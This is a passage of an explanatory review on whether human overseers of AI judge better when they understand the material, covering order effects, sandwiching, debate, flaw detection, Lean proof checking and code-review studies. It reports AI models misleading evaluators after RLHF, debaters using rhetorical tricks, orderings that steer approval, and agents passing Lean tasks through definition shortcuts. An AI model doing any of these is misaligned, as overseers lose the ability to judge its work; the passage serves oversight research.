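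The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Under the simple belief-adjustment model, a source should have equal influence in either position when the two sources agree half the time, as they did here. The reviews fit that prediction but the AI summaries didn't, so the effect of order depends on the source. The experiment can't show which order led to better judgements, because there is no correct attitude to a dog leash.

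People who judge first still give the AI's answer a lot of weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then revised their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate in their final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, so it is not necessarily a bias.

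How far people move toward an AI's answer also depends on the explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted sale prices on their own and then with an AI's help. Those who got no explanation stayed closer to their first answers, while those who saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction, calculated with a common method called SHAP, tended to move closer to that prediction.

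In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they chose the missing picture in a pattern. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

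When the AI disagreed with the students, their initial confidence strongly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Those who gave the lowest confidence rating switched 82% of the time, and those who gave the highest switched 36% of the time. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect people from the AI's errors, but it may also stop them from correcting their own.

Asking for an early verdict has another drawback. White and colleagues ran four experiments with 868 people who answered surveys about their organisations. People gave an item a more contrasting rating when they had rated the previous item than when they had only read it. An official who records a favourable first impression might react more strongly to the unfavourable figures that follow.

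None of these experiments compared people who judged cases before seeing the AI's answer with people who judged the same cases after seeing it, so it is uncertain how much accuracy overseers gain by judging first. For an epidemiologist, judging first is probably worth the extra minutes, because it also records what she thought before the AI could influence her. An official who doesn't yet understand conditional probability would be doing little more than guessing. The official should have the lessons first, then the raw figures, and see the AI's recommendation only after reaching a provisional verdict. The novice's page should therefore open with the question the official has to answer and leave out the AI's recommendation.

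### Letting readers choose their own path

Letting readers choose what to look at next can also limit the influence of a fixed order. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested explorable proofs, which offer this choice through linked steps. Sixteen computer science undergraduates used explorable proofs for some theorems and a chatbot for others. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. They referred to specific steps in 38% of answers with the explorable proofs and 11% with the chatbot.

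Participants were no better at putting the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. They placed 59% correctly after using the explorable proofs and 64% after using the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can apparently understand how the parts of an argument fit together without remembering the order in which they appeared.

A similar page for the official could link each claim to the figures behind it. The official could change the number of women with cancer in the study from 25 to 2,500 and see the confidence interval narrow, or go straight to the survival argument and ask what it depends on. That would make it harder for an author to hide a weak step near the end.

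But whoever makes the links still controls which paths are available. When Kambhamettu and colleagues checked one of their proofs, the software had found 19 of its 22 links. A reader can't follow a missing link, and a novice may not know which of the others to follow. Choosing what to read doesn't prevent biased first impressions either. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, participants chose which items to inspect, and what they saw early still affected how much they relied on the AI.

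### Whoever sets the order can steer the overseer

Order can change people's answers without teaching them anything. White and colleagues describe a Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When the question about Clinton came first, 50% of people said Clinton was honest and 68% said Gore was. When the question about Gore came first, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to three.

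People may not notice such an influence. Participants in the product study consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes moved their ratings more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar gap between influence and awareness. An AI gave people the same recommendation and evidence, with or without arguments tailored to their circumstances. With the tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% without them. The tailored arguments did not detectably change people's ratings of the AI's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

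That study changed the arguments and kept their order the same, but an AI could personalise the order too. Munduku and Negre's software needed only four short texts from each person to find an order that helped them understand. A developer could use the same kind of profile to find the order most likely to win a person's approval. For the official, this might mean putting the survival argument where it is most persuasive and the false alarms where they are least off-putting. A fact-checker would not catch this if every sentence were true.

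The order of an explanation can influence overseers without anyone intending it. If developers train an AI on overseers' approvals, the training will favour orders that win more approvals, whether they help overseers understand or just steer them towards approving. Even a default order, such as an alphabetical list of files in a code review, can influence reviewers because it determines what they see first.

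The health authority could reduce the risk by having someone else arrange the AI's evidence, or by giving two officials the same evidence in opposite orders. If one approved the test and the other rejected it, the order might have affected their decisions, and the authority could ask for a third opinion. Using two officials would take more staff time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

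### Tests that would separate teaching from steering

Researchers need to include wrong AI outputs as well as correct ones to tell whether an order of explanation helps overseers understand or steers them towards approval. If it helps them understand, they should accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, but if it steers them towards approval, they will accept more of both. The following figures are invented to show the difference.

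| Order | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Overall accuracy if half are correct | Overall accuracy if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| One that teaches | 88% | 28% | 80% | 86.4% |
| One that steers | 88% | 52% | 68% | 84% |

If 90% of the outputs are correct, steering raises overall accuracy from 78% to 84%, which looks like an improvement, but overseers now miss more than half of the errors.

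Cohen and colleagues report results for correct and wrong AI answers separately. In their study of logic questions from an American law school admission test, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones, and gave the right answer themselves for 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. When students also saw explanations by a language model, these scores were 89.2% and 47.5%. Both scores improved, as one would expect from an explanation that teaches. The study compared kinds of help in groups of 20 students, but researchers could use the same two scores to compare orders of explanation.

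A suitable experiment for the official's page would independently vary the order of the lessons and the order of the evidence. Half of the participants would get the lessons in an order that follows the prerequisite map, and half in an order that breaks it. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned to see the favourable evidence first or last. If following the prerequisite order helps people learn, participants who get that order should score higher on a comprehension test and be better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If the order of the evidence only sways people, it should raise or lower their acceptance of good and bad recommendations alike, without changing their comprehension. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 52% in the acceptance of wrong outputs, the experiment would need about 540 people if each judged one wrong output.

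Researchers could also bring participants back a week later to judge a new recommendation with figures but no explanation. Anything they had learned about false alarms or survival should still help them, but the order of the earlier explanation should no longer sway their judgment.

Finally, researchers could measure how much order alone can change people's verdicts by having one team arrange a fixed set of sentences to win approval and another arrange the same sentences to get a rejection. The difference between the two acceptance rates would show how much influence the person choosing the order has. Repeating the experiment with people who had already had the lessons would show whether understanding the material makes overseers harder to influence.

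## Experiments on whether understanding makes better overseers

The most direct test would be to teach a random half of a group of overseers the background to an AI's outputs, then compare how well the two halves judge those outputs. The health lessons in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda were close to such a test, but involved no AI. Experiments with AI have mostly varied the help that overseers get while judging. Their evidence on background knowledge comes from comparing people who already had different amounts of it, and who may also have differed in motivation or general ability.

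### Sandwiching

To score overseers, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the overseers but have known answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, proposed a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise an AI that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the AI without expert help, and the experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. The aim is to find a supervision method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert exists to mark the results.

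Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first demonstration in 2022. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
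| Model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it to define terms before asking for an answer. Some checked for contradictions by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

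The results come from only four people per task. They saw the correct answer after each question and so could learn when to trust the model, but real overseers rarely get that feedback. The researchers also left out one person per task who had outperformed the model without help. Even when the group's combined vote was as confident as possible, only 81% of its exam answers were right.

The participants may not have needed to evaluate the model's arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This would fit participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, but harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which could also explain the pattern. Suppose an official knows 40% of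 the answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. By following this rule, the official would score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%, without judging any of the model's arguments. If the model already knew everything the official knew, the rule would do no better than the model alone, so this advantage should shrink as models improve.

Later researchers have often used weaker AI models in place of the non-experts, which is cheaper but reveals little about people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A non-expert who can't fully specify what they want guides a model as it writes a requirements document, and an expert evaluator judges how well the document matches the non-expert's intentions. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported that no leading AI developer had yet been documented using scalable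 oversight methods of this kind in production.

### Judging an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time, so participants could have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave. They knew that the AI was usually right but not always.

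In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below GPT-3.5's. Half of the participants had first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

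*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a similar benefit when people had to choose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some people got a conventional explanation, and others got "evaluative" help, which weighs the options instead of defending one. When the AI made an error, people with evaluative help chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people with a conventional explanation.

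In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants had one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases. In 20 of the 72, the AI had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, about one in five of the AI's errors, participants corrected the error through skilful questioning, either by spotting contradictions in the AI's responses or by piecing the answer together after questioning it in different ways. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses.

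People who were good with numbers or formal logic did somewhat better (correlations of 0.25 and 0.15). Scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not predict how well people did. To find out whether good questioning could be copied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's approach on new questions. Imitating one person, who had held unusually long conversations, raised its score from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the length simply gave the model more room to reconsider. They also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or lied skillfully.

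The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer written by GPT-4, and half also received its suggestions for what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

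Looking things up made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what you already believe. A wrong answer may contain nine true statements and one false one, and someone who looks up the true ones will feel reassured. The official could confirm every figure in the screening recommendation and become surer of the survival argument.

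Participants with experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not do detectably better. This is only weak evidence that background knowledge doesn't help, because the analysis pooled questions from all the subjects, and medical training doesn't help with questions about contracts.

Ten more people answered the same questions without any AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58.3%. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the top two had done their research, and it did no better than when asked the questions directly. It is unknown why these two did so well. Not seeing the AI's answers may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two lowest scorers hadn't seen them either.

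### What judges bring to a debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that each debater will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome false beliefs. They recruited non-experts so that about half began with a true belief about a topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about American policy on them. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but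 went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The gain from debate doesn't by itself show that debate led judges to the truth. The debate group started below 50%, so answering at random would also have raised its score. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 53 is within the normal range for 92 coin tosses. Debate did evidently weaken some false beliefs. The evidence that it led judges to the truth is somewhat stronger for groups, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence.

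*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 with judges who were sceptical of it. Both groups reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, but debate helped those who accepted the consensus more. This suggests that people with better background beliefs benefit more from debate. But when a single AI argued against their beliefs, the accuracy of the judges who accepted the consensus fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A correct belief may be easy to argue away if the person holding it doesn't understand the reasons for it.

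The best evidence on judges' reasons comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The order of speakers also mattered.

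Only 30% of the people who read a debate with a trick in it could tell which side had used it. Those who could tell chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Some stories may have had clearer physical clues, which could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues could test whether focusing on physical evidence improves accuracy by telling a random half of the judges to do so.

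Critique is a simpler kind of help, in which an AI lists possible flaws in an output. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found alone. The overseer no longer has to think of each flaw, but still has to decide whether it is real.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose the official rejects the screening recommendation because the study included only 25 women with cancer. Rejecting it is correct, but mainly because five-year survival can't show that screening saves lives. The AI then makes the same survival argument with a study of 2,500 women, and the official approves the recommendation. An experiment that recorded only the first verdict would have counted the official as a successful overseer.

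*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on scalable oversight records only whether judges reach the right verdict. Judges who reject flawed answers without finding the flaw may be relying on a shortcut, such as distrusting long answers, that will fail on harder problems. To let researchers test whether judges find the flaws, the paper provides questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with flawed solutions in which experts have identified the errors.

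They found that detecting a flawed solution and naming the error are separate abilities. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting that a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying what was wrong. People also struggled to name errors. On medical questions chosen because they had misled AI models, a clinician identified the same error as the reference experts in only 34% of flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model.

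The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might correctly conclude that a program is faulty but attribute the fault to a line that works. Human experts correctly explained what was wrong with 26% of these arguments, and the best model did so for 40%. The experts often disagreed, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear cases. Recchia and colleagues also noticed that both people and models tended to miss subtle errors when an argument's conclusion was correct, so an overseer who already knows the answer may be a poor judge of the reasons for it.

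Wrong reasons can also do damage when someone acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an AI model that correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem, then changed its answer to 7 after a second model, reviewing the solution, objected that some of the circles must coincide. An official who sends back a sound recommendation with a confident but mistaken objection could likewise get a worse one in return.

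Experts can miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. They detected 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

### Clear explanations that mislead

An explanation can be accurate and easy to understand and still leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of how an AI predicted disease. For each kind, participants judged two statements. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer".

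The easiest explanation to understand was a chart showing how the prediction would change if a patient's glucose or body mass index changed, and 85% of participants answered the first kind of question about it correctly. Far fewer recognised that the chart could not show whether these were the two most influential of the seven measurements. A harder explanation gave the smallest change that would alter the prediction. For that one, 53% answered the first kind of question correctly and 39% recognised what it could not show, the highest share for any of the four explanations. People who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

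People who did well on questions about what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left out. This is a problem for the idea that comprehension leads to good judgement, at least if researchers measure comprehension only with questions about the explanation's content. The official could answer every question about the 80% and the 7.8% correctly and still assume, because the statistics were so clear, that the page had also shown that the test saves lives. A better comprehension test would include questions that can't be answered from the page.

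Training can make this problem worse. Developers often reward language models for answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training increased people's approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. On programming tasks, people's share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They became more likely to accept wrong programs, often confidently. Nobody had told the model to deceive them, whereas Liu and colleagues had instructed their debaters to use tricks.

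A model trained with a more accurate reward misled people much less often when it was wrong. Overseers who understand more could help by giving more accurate approvals. But if they share a blind spot, such as trusting survival figures, training will favour arguments that exploit it.

### Checking an answer without understanding how the AI found it

An overseer may not need to follow an AI's reasoning if there is a good way to test its answer. Osano uses the term "bounded check" for a quick test that doesn't require redoing the work. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. Suppose an AI reports that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that the matrix stretches it by a factor of 3.

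- The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.
- The second row gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
- The result is (3, 3), which is 3 times (1, 1), so the AI is right.

Someone who can follow these steps can confirm the answer without knowing how to find an eigenvector. No similar test can show whether a growing population will keep growing exponentially or level off. Osano calls judging this an unbounded check because it takes about as much competence as building the model, and sometimes more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. He concludes that people should delegate only work they can verify independently.

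Proofs are usually hard to check. Osano cites research by Selden and Selden (2003) in which undergraduates often misjudged whether an argument proved a theorem, and may have relied on surface features such as its format and symbols. A proof assistant like Lean limits what a reader has to check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first shows that a ≤ c, and then that a ≤ c + 1. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the kernel has to understand what the theorem says but can skip the proof.

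#### Seventeen million lines and one sentence

This can save a lot of reading. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *ProofVMM* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The hypothesis itself fits in a sentence: apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½.

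A reader still needs to know what the zeta function is. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, it is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Elsewhere this sum doesn't settle on a value, so mathematicians extend the function by analytic continuation. All of the zeros lie in the extended part. If a Lean file defined the function only where the sum works, the function would have no zeros, and the claim that all its zeros have a real part of ½ would be true but worthless. The kernel would accept a proof of that claim, and only a reader who knew about the extension would see the problem, so someone has to audit the statement as well as rerun the kernel. *ProofVMM* cites an independent review that did both for a Lean codebase.

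Faulty definitions are a practical problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that completed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In a simple example from *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. The library can then contain a correct proof that every "IsPrime" number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes "IsPrime" means prime will think this is true of all primes, but it fails for 2 and 3.

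Software can help with part of the audit. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a proof with 1.9 million lines of Lean and automatic reports that list the assumptions behind a theorem and any unfinished steps. The mathematicians still had to check that the definitions matched the geometry they had in mind. Definitions also rely on other definitions, and a library update can change them, so the amount to read grows with the number of theorems a person wants to use.

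When a machine has checked a proof, people can skip the items on a prerequisite map that they need only to follow the proof. KnowTeX, the graph-drawing tool, links these items with solid lines. People still need to understand the ideas in the statement, which KnowTeX links with dashed lines. For the Riemann hypothesis, these include complex numbers, infinite sums and analytic continuation.

A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that its explanation in ordinary language is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that people could accept a wrong explanation because they think Lean has verified it. This matters more to someone who wants to apply the proof's methods elsewhere than to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

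#### What the official can leave to a check

The screening recommendation contains both kinds of check.

| Claim in the recommendation | Available check | What the official must still know |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% of women who test positive have cancer | a calculator | what each percentage is a percentage of |
| The test finds between 61% and 91% of cancers | a statistics program | what the range means, and whether the women studied resemble those the authority would invite |
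| Better five-year survival shows that the test saves lives | no quick check | why earlier diagnosis lengthens survival even if nobody lives longer |
| The benefits justify the false alarms | no quick check | what the harms are and how much they matter to the women |

With the calculator and the statistics program, the official doesn't need to learn the formulas, but all four statistical ideas stay on the map because the official needs them to interpret the results. Neither these tools nor a Lean proof would expose the flaw in the survival argument, because its arithmetic is correct.

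If a good randomized trial exists, the official could replace the survival argument with the easier question of whether fewer women died in the group offered screening than in the group not offered it. To answer it, the official must understand proportions, sampling variation and random assignment, but not how screening changes the date of diagnosis. The official would still need to know to ask for deaths instead of survival, or have an epidemiologist who would insist on it.

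## Records of working code reviewers, and proposals to test their understanding

Programmers who review each other's code make the same kind of decision as the official, but they do so many times a week and leave records. In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared program, then approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. On GitHub, a popular site for this work, the colleague submits the changed files as a "pull request" and reviewers comment on particular lines.

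GitHub and most similar tools list changed files alphabetically by file path. This order is predictable and easy to program, but it ignores how the files depend on one another. A file in the "app" folder comes before one in "core", even if a reviewer can't understand the first without the second.

### A bug in the first file or the last

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained only tests. Later files might have needed fewer comments for some other reason, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

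In one experiment, 106 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted bug, and the order of the two bugs was random. One bug was in a shop's discount rules: customers at levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off according to the documentation, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to British orders.

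| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

When each bug is analysed separately, the difference is statistically significant only for the discount rule. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers had to read the documentation and compare it with the code to find this bug, whereas experienced programmers recognise a missing break on sight. If so, position matters most for errors that take some understanding to notice. But with only one bug of each kind, the contrast could easily be due to chance.

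Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they probably paid less attention as they went on. The researchers kept links between the files to a minimum, with none between the first and the last. The experiment is therefore good evidence that being last is a disadvantage, but it doesn't test whether reviewers should see prerequisites first.

Afterwards, 73% of participants said that position had not affected whether they found the discount bug. Fregnan and colleagues treat this as a sign that reviewers are unaware of the effect. However, a gap of 25 percentage points could arise even if position made no difference to three quarters of reviewers, which means that many of these participants may have been right.

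### The same question in 330,343 pull requests

If reviewers miss more bugs in later files, those files should need more repairs afterwards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit (a saved set of edits) described with a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in position 30.

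The correlation between a file's position and missed bugs was only 0.022, and position may not have caused even that, because files were not assigned to positions at random. Files with names early in the alphabet may do different jobs from later ones, and the researchers did not control for each file's complexity. These differences could also hide a real effect of position, since the researchers point out that early files may often be central ones that are more prone to bugs.

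Another problem is that the size of the pull request alone might account for the difference of 4.8 percentage points between the first and thirtieth positions. Missed bugs were much less common in pull requests with ten files (35.1%) than in those with two or three (over 60%) or more than 20 (over 59%). Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth, so the figure for first position includes many ten-file pull requests and the figure for position 30 includes none.

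Rahman and colleagues cite the earlier experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file. The 64% refers to odds, and only for the discount bug. The odds of finding that bug were 34 to 22 (1.55) when it was in the first file and 18 to 32 (0.56) when it was in the last, which is 64% lower. This means 61% of reviewers found it in the first file and 36% in the last.

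Even so, the gap of 25 percentage points in the experiment is far larger than the gap of 4.8 points in the records. One reason is that every participant had a bug to find, but many files in real projects have none. Suppose one file in ten contains a bug that a reviewer could catch, and that reviewers miss 39% of these bugs in the first file and 64% in the last, as they did with the discount rule. Reviewers would then miss bugs in 3.9% of first files and 6.4% of last files, a gap of only 2.5 points.

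Errors in the measure also make any real effect harder to detect. A later "fix" may repair a much older bug or respond to a new requirement, which helps explain why the method labels more than half of all files as having a missed bug. It also leaves out some real bugs because the next change to the file did something else. Reviewers can also ignore the listed order, and automated tests may catch what they miss. The two results are therefore compatible, but the records add little to the experiment's evidence that position matters.

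The same records show why comment counts are a poor measure of oversight. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 9%. A file without comments may therefore be correct, or it may not have been read carefully. Files with comments were slightly more likely to need a fix later, probably because reviewers comment more on files that look troublesome.

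### The orders reviewers want and the orders they follow

In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers from 67 countries, and only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order the best for code review. More than half said it made them switch context more often, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. About two thirds wanted tools that group files by dependency or let them choose the order. The survey went to more than 6,000 developers, and those annoyed by their tools may have been more likely to reply.

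Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined 23,241 pull requests and found that reviewers departed from the default alphabetical order when commenting on 44.6% of them. In 20.6% of these, reviewers went from the largest change to the smallest, and in 17.6% they began with the files most similar to the pull request's description. Where a pull request changed both tests and ordinary code, reviewers dealt with the tests first in 29% of cases. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because any ordering rule will match about half the time when a reviewer comments on only two files.

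Reviewers who commented out of order also commented on a larger share of the files. They may have been more thorough to begin with, so this doesn't show that the order helped them. The researchers could see when reviewers wrote comments but not when they read each file, and did not check for dependency order.

In a smaller study, *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli logged which files reviewers opened in 292 review sessions at a company with about 20 developers. Reviewers started with the first file on the list in 53% of sessions, but only 37% of their later moves were to the next file on the list. The default order seems to influence where people start more than where they go next.

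#### Does dependency order help?

Baum and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and surveyed 201 reviewers, and used the results to develop principles for a better order. Related parts of a change should stay together, and information should come before the reader needs it. Where these principles conflict, grouping takes priority. For example, if parts A and B are related and C is not, both A B C and C A B are better than A C B. The same reasoning supports keeping the official's lessons on sampling variation and confidence intervals together.

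These principles describe what reviewers believed would help. The researchers tested them in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 participants, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed one small and two large changes. The results favoured the recommended orders, but too weakly for a reliable conclusion, and the study had fewer participants than planned. Participants with more working memory were better at finding only the bugs that required combining information from several places. If dependency order helps, it should help most with these bugs.

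Other experiments give little more support. According to Baum and colleagues, Geffen and Maoz (2016) found that people tended to understand code more efficiently when related methods were next to each other, but this result was not statistically significant either. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), by di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, found that splitting a large change into smaller ones did not help reviewers understand its purpose or find more bugs. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment with 93 developers in which those who read the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests than the others did, but the same share of the bugs in the ordinary code. This is easier to explain by developers paying more attention to what they read first than by the tests preparing them to understand the code.

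Reviewers ask for dependency order, but researchers have not yet shown that it works. A larger version of the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues could settle the question. It would need files that actually depend on one another, and bugs that a reviewer can find only by understanding that dependency.

### How much review AI-written code gets

Most of these studies are about code that people wrote, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. The companies' review records are not public, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing pull requests, with the nine months to June 2026.

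By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter had risen by 183%.

Reviewers still looked at most AI-written pull requests. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by the end of the study.

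The number of comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, and by June 2026 it was 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-written ones and 46% for the others. Multiplying these figures by the growth in code per contributor gives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as they used to, but over nearly three times as much code. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of pull requests. Comments could also have become rarer because the code is cleaner, because more of it is routine, or because AI reviewers now point out the simple problems.

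AI reviewers have become common. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, up to November 2025. AI agents started 55.7% of them, although the researchers had selected projects that used AI reviewers. Only 2.3% of the conversations were people reviewing agent-written code, and these took 11.8% more rounds than conversations about human-written code. In a further 928 conversations, an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of these the code was its own.

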